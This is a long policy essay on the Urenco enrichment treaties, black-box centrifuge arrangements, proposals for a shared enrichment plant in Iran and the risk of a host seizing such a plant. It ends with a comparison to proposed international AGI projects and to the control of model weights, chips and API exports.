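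Britain could face objections to either plant over the word "commercial". The panel argues that military production inside Urenco would conflict with the company's founding principles, because the governments created it for commercial enrichment. Britain could answer that the Ministry of Defence would be a paying customer like any other. But if selling enriched uranium to the navy is commercial, a separate plant run by a contractor for profit might break the ban on rivals. Britain could avoid this problem by owning the separate plant and using its uranium only for British submarines. If Britain later sold some to another country's navy, its partners would have a stronger case that the plant broke the ban.

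Article IV(2) is probably the biggest obstacle to a separate plant. It stops a government from using information it has received under the treaty for anything outside the partnership, "except as may otherwise be agreed". The treaty set up that partnership to exploit centrifuges commercially, so a national military programme is hard to describe as part of it. The panel states that the Almelo treaty alone would not restrict Britain's military use of jointly developed information or equipment, which is true of Article VI but overlooks Article IV(2).

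Article IV(2) does not specify who must agree or in what form. The natural reading is that the other governments must agree, since the restriction protects them. A written reservation made when the company was founded would meet this condition, and new letters from the Dutch and German governments might too. The Dutch letter of June 2026 could already be evidence of Dutch agreement, though it was addressed to the Dutch parliament and not to Britain.

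Britain might also avoid Article IV(2), which restricts information passed to a government, through a black-box arrangement. If ETC delivered, installed and maintained sealed centrifuges, British officials could run a military plant without learning how the machines work. Whether this satisfied the treaty would depend on how broadly the partners interpreted "information".

Britain could also free itself from Article IV(2) by leaving the treaty, because that article is not among the duties that survive a withdrawal. As the treaty is worded, Britain could then use the knowledge it already had to make submarine fuel. But leaving would be a drastic step for a government that wants its partners' help, and it would not oblige ETC to supply anything.

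International law outside the Treaty of Almelo gives the partners no clear ground for refusal. The NPT bars them from acquiring nuclear weapons but does not ban them from helping an existing weapon state. It requires safeguards on exported material and equipment only when they go to non-weapon states, so the requirement would not cover centrifuges sent to Britain. The Dutch claim that the plan is compatible with international law is therefore probably right.

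### Could the partners still refuse?

The other governments' best chance of stopping a separate plant is through ETC, which Urenco and the French company Orano own equally. Like the Joint Committee, the committee of four governments that oversees ETC has no explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a member, so the Netherlands, Germany or France would have to act through its own representatives in the company. The International Panel on Fissile Materials notes that the Treaty of Cardiff's guarantee of supply would not cover a British military plant.

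Blocking such a sale would be easier for France than for Germany. Orano owns half of ETC, so Urenco cannot outvote it. The German third of Urenco amounts to only a sixth of ETC, and it belongs to RWE and E.ON rather than the government. A German refusal would succeed only if Urenco's or ETC's rules required unanimity for the sale, and those rules are not public. If the German government buys the shares, it will at least be able to vote them itself.

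France has little reason to object, since a veto would invite questions about its own practice. According to the panel, France's only enrichment plant, Georges Besse II, uses ETC's centrifuges and already supplies low-enriched uranium for French naval reactors.

Under company law, directors of an English company owe their duty to the company, so they cannot simply follow the orders of the government or shareholder that nominated them. A director who turned down a profitable contract would need a reason connected with the company, such as the risk of losing customers or political support elsewhere. The owners could avoid this if the company's constitution let the shareholders decide.

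Their export laws may give Germany and the Netherlands a more reliable way to refuse. Because Britain has left the European Union, sending centrifuge equipment from Jülich or Almelo to Capenhurst now requires an export licence. Either government could refuse a licence without a Joint Committee vote or any shareholder's consent. The Dutch government also requires an assurance of civil use for uranium exported outside the EU. If it applies that condition to Britain, a naval plant could not use uranium enriched at Almelo as feed.

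The effect of a refusal depends on where ETC can make the machines. It has a site at Capenhurst, and equipment already in Britain would not need a German or Dutch licence. But ETC does its central research and some of its manufacturing at Jülich, so a determined German government could at least delay the project and make it more expensive. The campaigners are right that Germany has some power to obstruct the project, though perhaps not through a vote in the Joint Committee.

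### Keeping submarine fuel out of warheads

A separate naval plant could be small. One with a capacity of 50 tonnes of separative work a year, the size planned for Urenco's first plants, could supply Britain with about 260 kilograms a year of uranium enriched to 90 per cent.

Britain says it would use the uranium only in reactors, which its 1995 moratorium on making material for weapons allows. Four of the five weapon states in the NPT observe such a moratorium, and the fifth, China, is thought to have stopped production but has made no commitment. France and Russia still enrich uranium for their navies, but according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, France uses low-enriched fuel and Russia is believed to use fuel below weapons grade. Britain would be making the same material that its moratorium forbids it to make for bombs, and other countries would have to rely on its word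 about the purpose. The United States will face the same problem if it resumes production for its navy.

The panel thinks Britain would need measures to prove that it was not diverting the uranium to weapons. The Ministry of Defence promised in 2024 to respect the moratorium but proposed no way for others to check. Inspectors could measure the highly enriched uranium leaving the plant and arriving at the fuel factory, and perhaps confirm that sealed fuel later went into a submarine. The navy would object to showing them the fuel's design, much as centrifuge operators once objected to opening their halls. The Hexapartite parties found a compromise for the halls, but inspectors there only had to check whether highly enriched uranium was present. A naval plant would always contain it, so inspectors would have to account for all of it until it was inside a reactor.

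## Admitting other countries without sharing the technology

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each worked on centrifuges before 1970, so each had a claim to see the results of their joint work. Countries that came later had no such claim, and Khan had made the three governments wary of showing designs to anyone new. Other countries have still taken part in enrichment in three ways without getting the technology. Iran and several European states paid for a French plant in return for part of its output. The United States let Urenco build and run a plant there. France obtained finished centrifuges for a plant that a French company runs. The American and French cases are black-box arrangements, in which a site receives working centrifuges but its owner or government gets no access to their design or manufacture.

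### Eurodif

In 1973 France founded Eurodif with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden to build a large enrichment plant at Tricastin. The plant opened in 1979 and used gaseous diffusion, which France already knew from its weapons programme. Each foreign partner could take a share of the enriched uranium proportional to its investment, but France kept the technology of the plant's porous barriers secret from them. French law alone governed the plant's operation, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, whereas Urenco is based on a treaty.

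Iran took over Sweden's 10 per cent stake in Eurodif in the mid-1970s. It held the stake through Sofidif, a holding company that was 60 per cent French and 40 per cent Iranian and owned a quarter of Eurodif. In 1974 the Shah also lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build Eurodif's plant, in return for the right to buy a tenth of its output. Three years later Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment.

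Eurodif never delivered fuel to Iran. After the 1979 revolution, the new government had little interest in nuclear power, cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. It then demanded the loan back with interest, while France argued that Iran owed money for the enrichment the Shah had ordered.

The quarrel lasted more than a decade and may have led to deaths. In November 1986 gunmen murdered Georges Besse, who had run Eurodif for years. Nephew and Clawson (2025), in *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, write that the killers acknowledged acting at Iran's behest, and that France agreed a week later to repay the loan but did not pay until 1991. But other accounts blame the French far-left group Action Directe, whose link to Iran is disputed, and date a first French payment of $330 million to November 1986.

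Under the settlement at the end of 1991, Iran received $1.6 billion in all for the loan and interest. French firms received compensation for the cancelled orders, partly from an export insurer, and Iran kept its indirect shareholding. By then Iran wanted nuclear power again and asked for enriched uranium under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. In 2007 the French foreign ministry said the settlement entitled Iran to profits from its stake but not to uranium or technology. UN sanctions had by then blocked those profits. Parts of the settlement are secret, so outsiders cannot check the ministry's account of it.

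Iranian officials still cite Eurodif as proof that they cannot rely on foreign fuel, though they tend to leave out that Iran cancelled the order first. But the episode does show a weakness in the model, because Iran owned a tenth of the company and still could not get any uranium out of France once the French government refused.

Italy's contract, by contrast, obliged it to take and pay for 23 per cent of the output, even though it had built fewer reactors than planned. As Italy and Iran cut back, the French stake grew and Eurodif became less multinational.

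### Urenco's plant in New Mexico

The United States could already make bombs without Urenco's machines and had its own centrifuge designs. Sealing the plant there mainly protected commercial secrets from an American rival that was developing a competing centrifuge, and limited the number of people who knew the European designs.

The three Almelo governments and the United States signed the Treaty of Washington on 24 July 1992, and it took effect on 1 February 1995, according to Verdragenbank's *Agreement regarding the establishment, construction and operation of a Uranium Enrichment installation* (1992). The German law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, printed the text in *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994). The treaty let Urenco send centrifuge technology to a joint venture with American companies so that the venture could build and operate one plant. An agreement from April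 1990 had protected the information the Europeans sent while the project was being planned.

The partners first wanted to build in Louisiana, but gave up in 1998 and later chose Eunice, New Mexico, where enrichment began in 2010. Urenco now owns the plant outright.

The conditions resemble Almelo's but restrict use more tightly. Almelo bans weapons-grade uranium for bombs but could still allow submarine fuel. Article III of the Treaty of Washington allows only "peaceful, non-explosive purposes". This limit covers the technology, the plant, the uranium inside it and any nuclear material produced with them, including plutonium that forms later in the fuel. This helps explain why the US government wanted other uranium for reactors that make tritium.

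Nephew and Clawson slightly overstate the case when they write that Americans have no access to the technology at Eunice, their example of a black box. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plant, needs some classified information to judge whether it is safe and secure. Its officials may use this information only for the purposes of the treaty, so they cannot pass it to an American competitor.

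### Centrifuges for France

By the early 2000s France wanted to replace the Eurodif plant, which used about as much electricity as three nuclear reactors produce. A centrifuge plant of similar capacity would need about 50 megawatts, less than a fiftieth as much. Areva, the French state nuclear company, decided to buy into Urenco's technology instead of developing its own. In November 2003 it agreed to buy half of ETC, the company to which Urenco moved its centrifuge research and manufacturing.

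Such a sale needed a treaty, which the three Almelo governments signed with France in Cardiff on 12 July 2005. It took effect a year later. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office published the text as *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). Urenco and Areva would share ownership of the centrifuge maker but, as the European Commission had asked, keep competing for enrichment customers.

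Owning half of ETC does not entitle Areva, now called Orano, to see its centrifuge designs. Article VII requires the governments to ensure that no direct or indirect shareholder gets classified information because it owns shares. The same rule applies to Urenco, which had developed the technology. Both companies became customers of ETC, which owns the secret designs.

The Quadripartite Committee supervises ETC. It works like the Joint Committee, with France as a fourth member and the same rule of unanimity, but its remit is narrower:

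| Decision | Joint Committee (three governments) | Quadripartite Committee (four governments) |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge technology leaving the member countries | Yes | Yes |
| Enriched uranium leaving the member countries | Yes | No |
| Sites of enrichment plants | Yes, for major plants | No |
| Sites of centrifuge factories | Yes, for major installations | Yes |
| Control of the company | Yes, for Urenco | Yes, for ETC |

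France therefore gained no vote on who buys Urenco's uranium, and the Almelo governments gained none on who buys Areva's. If a country like 1970s Brazil tried to buy fuel from Areva, the Netherlands could no longer hold up the sale in a committee and would have to rely on French export rules, even though the centrifuges used to enrich the uranium were developed partly in the Netherlands.

### The guarantee in Article II(6)

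France was about to depend on ETC for every new centrifuge. It had reason not to rely on shares alone, because it had itself refused uranium to a shareholder in Eurodif. Article II(6) of the Treaty of Cardiff gave it further protection by providing that nothing in the treaty may hinder the entitlement of Urenco and Areva to centrifuges "in such quantities as they certify is necessary" for their enrichment work.

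Each company only has to certify how many machines it needs, and no government has to approve the number. The neighbouring paragraphs bar ETC from discriminating between customers or plants within the four countries, and require the governments to help enrichment plants under the treaty get built and run. A partner that quarrelled with France about something else could hardly withhold centrifuges without breaking these promises, and none of the four can leave the treaty before 2036.

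The article only prevents the treaty from interfering with the entitlement, which presumably comes from the companies' contracts with ETC. It also names the companies and not their governments, so France could not certify a need of its own.

It is also unclear how the guarantee applies abroad. Article II(6) has no geographical limit, but Article III requires a unanimous vote before centrifuge technology leaves the four countries. If Areva certified that it needed machines for a plant in Asia, it could argue that a Dutch veto hindered its entitlement. The governments could answer that Article III takes precedence because it is the specific rule on transfers. That seems the better reading, because otherwise one company could send centrifuges anywhere by certifying that it needed them.

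### What France accepted in return

France had to ensure that no plant on its soil with ETC machines made weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. It also promised to place every such plant under IAEA inspection and keep it there. As a nuclear-weapon state, France had no such duty under the NPT, and at the start of 2005 its enrichment was still outside IAEA safeguards. The Almelo treaty never imposed such an explicit obligation on Britain.

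The French government and Areva also agreed not to do their own centrifuge research for commercial use unless they had first offered the project to ETC and ETC had declined it. So France got a modern plant, Georges Besse II, but will rely on a foreign design for as long as it enriches by centrifuge.

The security rules reflect the Khan affair, though the treaty does not mention him. Citizens of a fifth country may see information classified confidential or higher only if the Quadripartite Committee agrees, so a published treaty now contains an equivalent of the rule the Dutch ignored. If a government suspects a leak, its security agency must promptly tell the committee and the other countries' agencies, whichever country the secret came from. It must later report what it found and what it did to prevent another leak.

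### More plants in the United States

The Treaty of Washington covered a single plant and did not include France. When Urenco and Areva became interested in building more American plants with ETC's machines, five governments signed the Treaty of Paris on 24 February 2011. It took effect on 31 January 2012 and is published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012). Eunice remains under the Treaty of Washington. Areva planned a plant in Idaho but never built it. In 2024, Orano chose a site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for another plant.

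The Treaty of Paris repeats the limit to peaceful, non-explosive use and allows the United States to transfer the technology only back to the side it came from, either France or the three Almelo countries. If the treaty expires, the main restrictions continue for as long as any of the equipment or material remains in the United States. The inspection terms are weaker than those for France. The United States must add each plant to the list of plants the IAEA may choose to inspect, but the governments only "consider" that the agency should inspect it.

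The oddest part of the treaty is its annex on data. American law treats information about enrichment as secret from the moment somebody generates it, even if the machines are European. A Urenco engineer in Almelo could therefore lose the right to see readings from Urenco's own centrifuges in America. The governments had already agreed on a procedure for Eunice, and the Paris version works like this:

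1. The Europeans write a guide to the secret data they expect the plant to produce, including normal performance, extreme values and the ways in which centrifuges fail.
2. An American citizen at the plant, approved by the regulator, compares new data with the guide before anyone sends them to Europeans.
3. Data that fit the guide can go, since they tell the Europeans nothing new.
4. Data that do not fit go to the US government. If it thinks they may be new, it asks the European governments to show that they already know such things, without telling them what the data are.
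5. If the data do turn out to be new, the United States withholds them. It must then find a way to screen out similar data in future or negotiate a further agreement that would allow their release.

American officials also audit a random sample of what has already gone to Europe, every year or at some other interval. The annex calls new data a remote possibility, and it probably is, because ETC's machines have run in Europe for years. Still, the arrangement bars the host from learning how the machines work and the owner from learning anything new about them.

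The four arrangements differ most in who can cut off supply:

| | Eurodif | Eunice | Georges Besse II | Later American plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | None like Almelo | Washington, 1992 | Cardiff, 2005 | Paris, 2011 |
| Owner | France, with foreign investors | Urenco | Orano | Urenco or Orano |
| Operator | French company | Urenco's American subsidiary | Orano | The owner's American subsidiary |
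| Who may see inside the machines | France | Cleared specialists, and regulators as needed | ETC's cleared specialists, and regulators as needed | ETC's cleared specialists, and regulators as needed |
| Who can stop supply | France could stop the uranium | Any Almelo government could stop new machines | Nobody, without breaching Article II | Any of the four European governments could stop new machines |
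| Barred use | Set by French law | Anything not peaceful, and any explosive | Weapons-grade uranium for explosives | Anything not peaceful, and any explosive |

France cannot use its vote to cut off the plant at Eunice, because the Treaty of Cardiff forbids any action under it that would impede the Treaty of Washington. The United States can stop any American plant by refusing or withdrawing its licence.

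### The expert group of 2005

The most thorough official comparison of Urenco and Eurodif is the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005). A group of independent experts wrote it after Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, appointed them in June 2004 to study whether countries should share sensitive nuclear plants. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, attributes the debate largely to the prospect of more countries acquiring such plants.

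The group thought both companies had succeeded, although neither began as a non-proliferation project. It praised Urenco for leaving political decisions to the Joint Committee and business decisions to its managers, but acknowledged the company's early troubles. In 1974 the partners gave up on a single centrifuge design and let each country develop its own. They had meant to share the cost of every plant equally, but by the mid-1970s the host country paid two thirds, and later 90 per cent. For much of the 1970s and 1980s Urenco was in practice three national companies working in partnership, and it became a unified business only in 1993.

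The group rated Eurodif better at preventing proliferation, because only France ever held the technology. But it noted that the other members had no part in management and, when the plant needed new technology, had to pay their share while trusting France's confidential assessment of the risks. The group concluded that Urenco's model suits countries that have their own know-how, and Eurodif's suits those that do not.

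That conclusion is sensible, but the praise for Urenco is too generous. The group's chapter on enrichment mentions only in general terms that cooperation may spread know-how, and it does not discuss Khan, whose theft is the obvious objection to sharing designs among partners. Its claim that dividing political from commercial decisions had "never disrupted" operations is also hard to reconcile with the delays over fuel for Brazil.

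The group wanted countries to join shared plants voluntarily. The NPT allows national enrichment plants, so a ban on them would change the treaty's bargain. The group thought states without nuclear weapons would accept such a ban only if it also bound the nuclear-weapon states and came with further steps towards disarmament.

Two later schemes, both listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011), drew on these ideas. Russia opened a centre at Angarsk in Siberia where, much as in Eurodif, foreign partners could buy a share and a claim to enriched uranium but got no technology. Germany proposed a "Multilateral Enrichment Sanctuary", a plant with sealed centrifuges on land that a host country would hand over to the IAEA to administer. Nobody has built one. It would have addressed Iran's complaint about Eurodif, since no single government could have held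 back the fuel, but the host's army could still have seized the plant.

### A shared plant for Iran

Most proposals to copy Urenco or Eurodif since then have tried to settle the dispute over Iran's enrichment programme. They differ on where the plant should be. Around the start of 2006, Russia suggested a joint venture on Russian soil, in which Iran would pay for enrichment and give up its own enrichment programme. Iran gave mixed responses to the offer, which was uncomfortably similar to its earlier arrangement with Eurodif.

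An article in The Forward proposed keeping the plant in Iran under a treaty between Iran, France, Germany and Britain. The treaty would create a commercial partnership with the governments as shareholders. Iran would lease all its enrichment equipment to the partnership and promise not to enrich outside it. An international company would run the plants, with Western scientists and engineers on site day and night. In 2015 researchers at Princeton University also proposed turning Iran's national programme into a multinational one, because the main limits in the nuclear deal then under negotiation would expire after ten to fifteen years.

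These plans adopted Urenco's shared ownership but could not copy its secrecy, because Iran already had centrifuges that it had developed from designs Khan supplied. A black box would protect the technology only if the partners brought in better machines, and Nephew and Clawson advise the United States to rule that out. The Treaty of Cardiff would also require all four governments to agree before any ETC technology went to Iran.

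On 31 May 2025 American negotiators reportedly offered Iran a regional enrichment consortium. A few days later Nephew and Clawson of the Washington Institute, one of them a former American envoy on Iran, judged a workable version possible but unlikely. Iran did not want to be merely an investor in a plant abroad, and Washington had refused to accept large-scale enrichment inside Iran. They added that the region had no shortage of reactor fuel, so the plant would have little commercial purpose. Urenco, by contrast, had customers from the start, and the IAEA's experts had warned that a shared plant needs a sound economic case.

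War overtook the offer. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025, and by November 2026 another conflict had lasted eight months, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, Iran weigh proposals as mediation efforts intensify*. Qatar was carrying proposals between Iran and the United States. A draft from late October included the option of sending Iran's highly enriched uranium to a third country, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran-US draft proposes uranium transfer, Hormuz reopening within 7 days* (2026). Iran sent its own proposal on 5 November but would discuss it only after Washington met seven demands, according to Arab News' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). Officials who described the mediators' ideas to the *New York Times* gave no specifics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's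 future*.

The few terms reported in the press cover how far Iran may enrich uranium and what happens to its stockpile, not who would own the plants. A Qatari and Pakistani plan would cap enrichment in Iran at 3.67 per cent, according to Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026). This evidence is weak because Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was repeating unnamed sources cited by the broadcaster Al Arabiya. The next day, Iran's security chief repeated that the enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. A consortium may still be among the undisclosed proposals.

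Capping Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent would still leave a good reason to consider multinational control of its plant. Uranium at that level has already had about 64 per cent of the separative work that weapons-grade material needs.

### Can a host seize a sealed plant?

Sealing a centrifuge hides its design but does not stop the host country from seizing the machine and running it. The IAEA's experts described how a host might take over a shared plant. It could declare a political emergency, expel the foreign staff, end inspections by leaving the NPT, and run the machines alone. Applying this to Iran, Nephew and Clawson want negotiators to judge every centrifuge on Iranian soil as if Iran could one day seize it, whoever controls it at first. They do not think foreign staff would prevent a seizure, and warn that Iran could take even American inspectors hostage and use them as human shields.

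The experts replied that a seizure would at least be obvious. Expelling the partners' engineers would alarm everyone and invite retaliation, and they hoped this warning would give other governments the three months they might need to respond. That hope is optimistic for a plant of commercial size. Even a plant that supplies only one large reactor could do the enrichment work for a bomb in about 14 days, or in a little over four days if it started with reactor fuel. The host would also need time to rearrange the cascades, which could be the slowest step without the operators' help, but it could prepare for that secretly before it expelled anyone.

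A second reply is that a host that seized a sealed plant would get no spare parts or new machines. In 2005 Urenco designed its plants in Britain, made centrifuges in the Netherlands and did its research in Germany, so no one country could easily carry on alone. The lack of parts and machines would be a serious problem for a country that wanted to enrich for decades, but much less of one for a country that wanted a few bombs quickly. The host could also take the centrifuges apart and try to copy them.

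The experts also suggested legal barriers. A host could give up its right to leave the NPT, accept inspections that continue whatever happens, and promise to return the equipment if the partnership ends. The UN Security Council could treat a withdrawal as a threat to peace. These measures would make a seizure clearly illegal and might speed up the response, but they would probably do little to stop a government that has decided to build a bomb, because it already expects to break its promises.

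Choosing the right host offers better protection. France and the United States both had nuclear weapons and enrichment technology before ETC's machines arrived, so they would have gained little by seizing a plant. For the same reason, the good record of Eunice and Georges Besse II is almost no evidence of how a sealed plant would fare in a country that wanted its first bomb.

Whether a shared plant in Iran would be safer depends on the alternative. Nephew and Clawson in effect compare it with no enrichment in Iran, so they see any plant as a new danger. The IAEA's experts compared shared plants with national ones under ordinary inspection. If Iran is going to enrich anyway, foreign engineers in a shared plant would make cheating there harder to hide, and the partners would learn quickly if Iran threw them out. But they might not notice a second, secret plant. The experts warned that a legitimate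 plant can provide cover for a secret one, because both need the same purchases and training, and because stray traces of enriched uranium no longer look suspicious.

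## How AI models differ from centrifuges, and what AI proposals borrow

A government that seized a sealed enrichment plant would have machines it could run but not easily replace. If it seized a data centre, it might find a finished AI model that it could copy in an afternoon. People who plan international AI projects have therefore thought hard about the countries that would host them. Their plans partly resemble the Treaty of Almelo, though apparently not because they studied it.

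### Four plans for a shared AI project

The most concrete plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task a person can, and more cheaply. The plan follows the example of Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a satellite network and voted largely in proportion to their investment. The AGI project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Half the computing capacity would be in the United States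 and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, in case the United States tried to take over the project.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership without the United States. Its members would be "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have AI talent and computing capacity but too little of either to reach the frontier alone. By the paper's count, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent. The partners would build a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, and share costs and licences. The blueprint does not name the hosts or divide up the votes. It recommends government oversight but freedom for the managers, because long searches for consensus have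 slowed earlier joint projects.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes almost the reverse, a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading companies. The data centres would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. Belfield considers voting by consensus or by simple majority, but expects the United States to reject both because it would fear gridlock or losing a vote. It would more likely consult its allies and then decide. The partnership would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, which has tiers of partner countries that reflect how much they pay and how much technology they receive. The allies' real power would be their ability to leave and take their money, engineers or chip-making equipment with them.

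*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) relies least on governments as owners. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI under the law of their host state, and investors and governments around the world could buy shares. The host would promise not to nationalise the business. Some data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort if the host broke its promise. Seizure by a host state is a risk for Urenco's partners, but Bostrom's plan uses the threat of it to deter the main host from breaking its promise.

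| | Where the plants or data centres stand | Owners | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | Three treaty states and the United States | A third for each treaty state or its companies | Three governments, unanimously, on exports and major sites |
| Forethought | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | The United States with 52 per cent, then other countries and investors | Countries, with votes weighted by investment |
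| Abecassis and colleagues | A few core facilities in member states | The members, on terms they have yet to settle | Managers, under government oversight |
| Belfield | The United States | The United States, allies and companies | The United States, after consulting |
| Bostrom | Several countries, as far as security allows | Shareholders worldwide | The company, under the host's law |

None of the four takes Urenco as its model. Belfield's list of industrial precedents includes jet engines and the catapult on a French aircraft carrier, but not Urenco. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and does not mention Urenco either. One of the closer references is in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which cites an article about the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of enriched uranium for countries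 whose supply fails. If people who plan AI projects are interested in Urenco, they have published little about it, so the comparison that follows has no existing literature to draw on.

The bridge-power plan comes closest to Urenco in its motive, because the Almelo governments also wanted to stop depending on an American supplier. But in 1970 all three already held centrifuge rights that they could pool, whereas private companies own today's leading AI models. Forethought's proposal would have one or more of these companies do the work under contract. A committee that supervises a contractor's technology starts from a weaker position than one that supervises technology its members own.

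### A plant and a file

An enrichment plant needs thousands of centrifuges, which few firms can make. Even after Khan's theft, Pakistan had to buy equipment abroad and build a plant.

Someone who steals a model gets the finished product. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a model's weights amount to a single computer file, and having that file is much the same as having trained the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in about four and a half hours.

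Copying also defeats the bookkeeping that nuclear inspection depends on. If somebody removes a cylinder of uranium from Gronau, the plant's accounts no longer balance, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it warned that data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, since a victim might not notice a theft, or might keep quiet about it as the Dutch did about Khan.

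Training a new model, or serving one to millions of people, is much harder to hide. Belfield estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of electricity and tens of millions of advanced chips. The centrifuge plant that France wanted in the early 2000s needed about 50 megawatts, a hundredth as much. A large AI data centre is therefore more like the old diffusion plants, which governments could find, than like a centrifuge plant, which can often be hidden. But a thief with a modest number of chips could still run a stolen model for a small group, which is enough for some dangerous uses.

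### What a committee like Almelo's could supervise

The Almelo governments rely on votes, national security agencies and inspectors. These methods suit some parts of AI much better than others.

| Part of AI | Nearest counterpart at Urenco | How well Almelo's methods would work |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Enrichment plants | Well for sites and size, less well for what the chips are doing |
| Chips | Centrifuges | Fairly well, if the members control the supply |
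| Weights | Enriched uranium, but easy to copy | Poorly without technical locks |
| Training methods | Centrifuge designs | Poorly |
| Staff knowledge | Engineers' knowledge | Worst of all |

Data centres are big and slow to build, so a committee could approve each site and its size, as the Joint Committee does for major plants. Inspecting the work inside would be harder. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips and learns from the replies whether they are busy, but not what they are computing. Centrifuge operators similarly let inspectors walk through their halls without opening the machines. Those inspectors can detect highly enriched gas by measuring a signal it gives off through a pipe, but the chip auditor may be unable to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one, since both keep the chips busy.

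**Chips** have the advantage that few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. An auditor could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal. But the bridge powers would be customers, because their blueprint assumes continued access to American chips. Their position would be closer to that of France, which buys its centrifuges from ETC, than to that of the three governments that founded Urenco. If the United States stopped the supply, the partners could not restore it, even by unanimous vote.

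A committee could forbid the transfer of model weights, but it could not rely on people to obey an ordinary export procedure and would need technical means to enforce the ban. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests hardware that keeps the weights in protected custody, which could also let countries verify one another's promises about where a model runs and who has access. The controls need to work the first time because, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out, a public release cannot be reversed. The paper considers such a release potentially much worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could then use the model too.

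**Training methods** are the recipes and shortcuts that let a developer get more out of its chips. They resemble centrifuge designs, and a government could classify them under rules like Almelo's second annex. But Almelo also relied on patents to work out what each country had contributed, and Abecassis and colleagues note that leading AI companies prefer trade secrets. A partner that wanted credit for its methods would have to reveal them first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that protecting these secrets is probably more neglected than protecting weights. Better methods also weaken any control over chips, because they let a developer train a powerful model with fewer of them.

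**Staff knowledge** is what Almelo itself protected least well. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observes that leading developers have become reluctant to publish even basic details, so improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies. An AI researcher who leaves has many possible employers, whereas a centrifuge engineer has few, most of them under government supervision. A joint AI project would also recruit from the same companies its staff might later join.

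### Selling a service or handing over the model

A power company can buy enrichment from Urenco without seeing a centrifuge, and an AI company can similarly let customers use a model without giving them the model itself. The customer sends a request through a website or a programming interface (API), the model runs on the AI company's computers, and the customer receives only the answer.

China used this distinction in the draft export controls it published on 16 October 2026. The draft adds 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would ban the export of some core AI technology, including the technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. Companies could still export technology in the restricted category if they followed the rules.

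The draft covers restricted models that a company deploys overseas, but not access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said websites and mobile apps would also be exempt, even when they run on a controlled model. The account also said that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad.

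The Treaty of Almelo is stricter about services than China's draft, which allows their export without a licence. Under the treaty, enriched uranium needs the same unanimous vote as a centrifuge to leave the three countries.

That makes sense for most uses of AI, partly because a supplier can stop access at once, whereas Urenco can't recall uranium it has already delivered. A model on a foreign server is more like an exported centrifuge, and worse, because a file doesn't wear out as a centrifuge does. China's line would also cover the equivalent of Urenco's sealed plant at Eunice.

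Even so, a customer with access to a model can ask it for help with an attack, or collect enough answers to train a competing model. Reactor fuel carries a similar risk, because most of the work of making bomb material has already been done by the time the fuel is produced. Customers, in turn, worry about the supplier's power to cut off access. Abecassis and colleagues warn that foreign providers could restrict, degrade or end a service, which is roughly what Iran says happened to it at Eurodif.

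A joint AI project would probably need separate rules for sending model weights abroad and for giving access through an API. Forethought's proposal partly does this, since countries outside the project would get cheap but restricted API access if they stopped training frontier models of their own. A committee could vote on each of the few proposals to send weights abroad, but with millions of API requests a day, it would have to approve types of customer and use in advance and trust the operator to apply the rules. The broad approval might then escape scrutiny, as Urenco's American deliveries apparently did.

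### The case against nuclear comparisons

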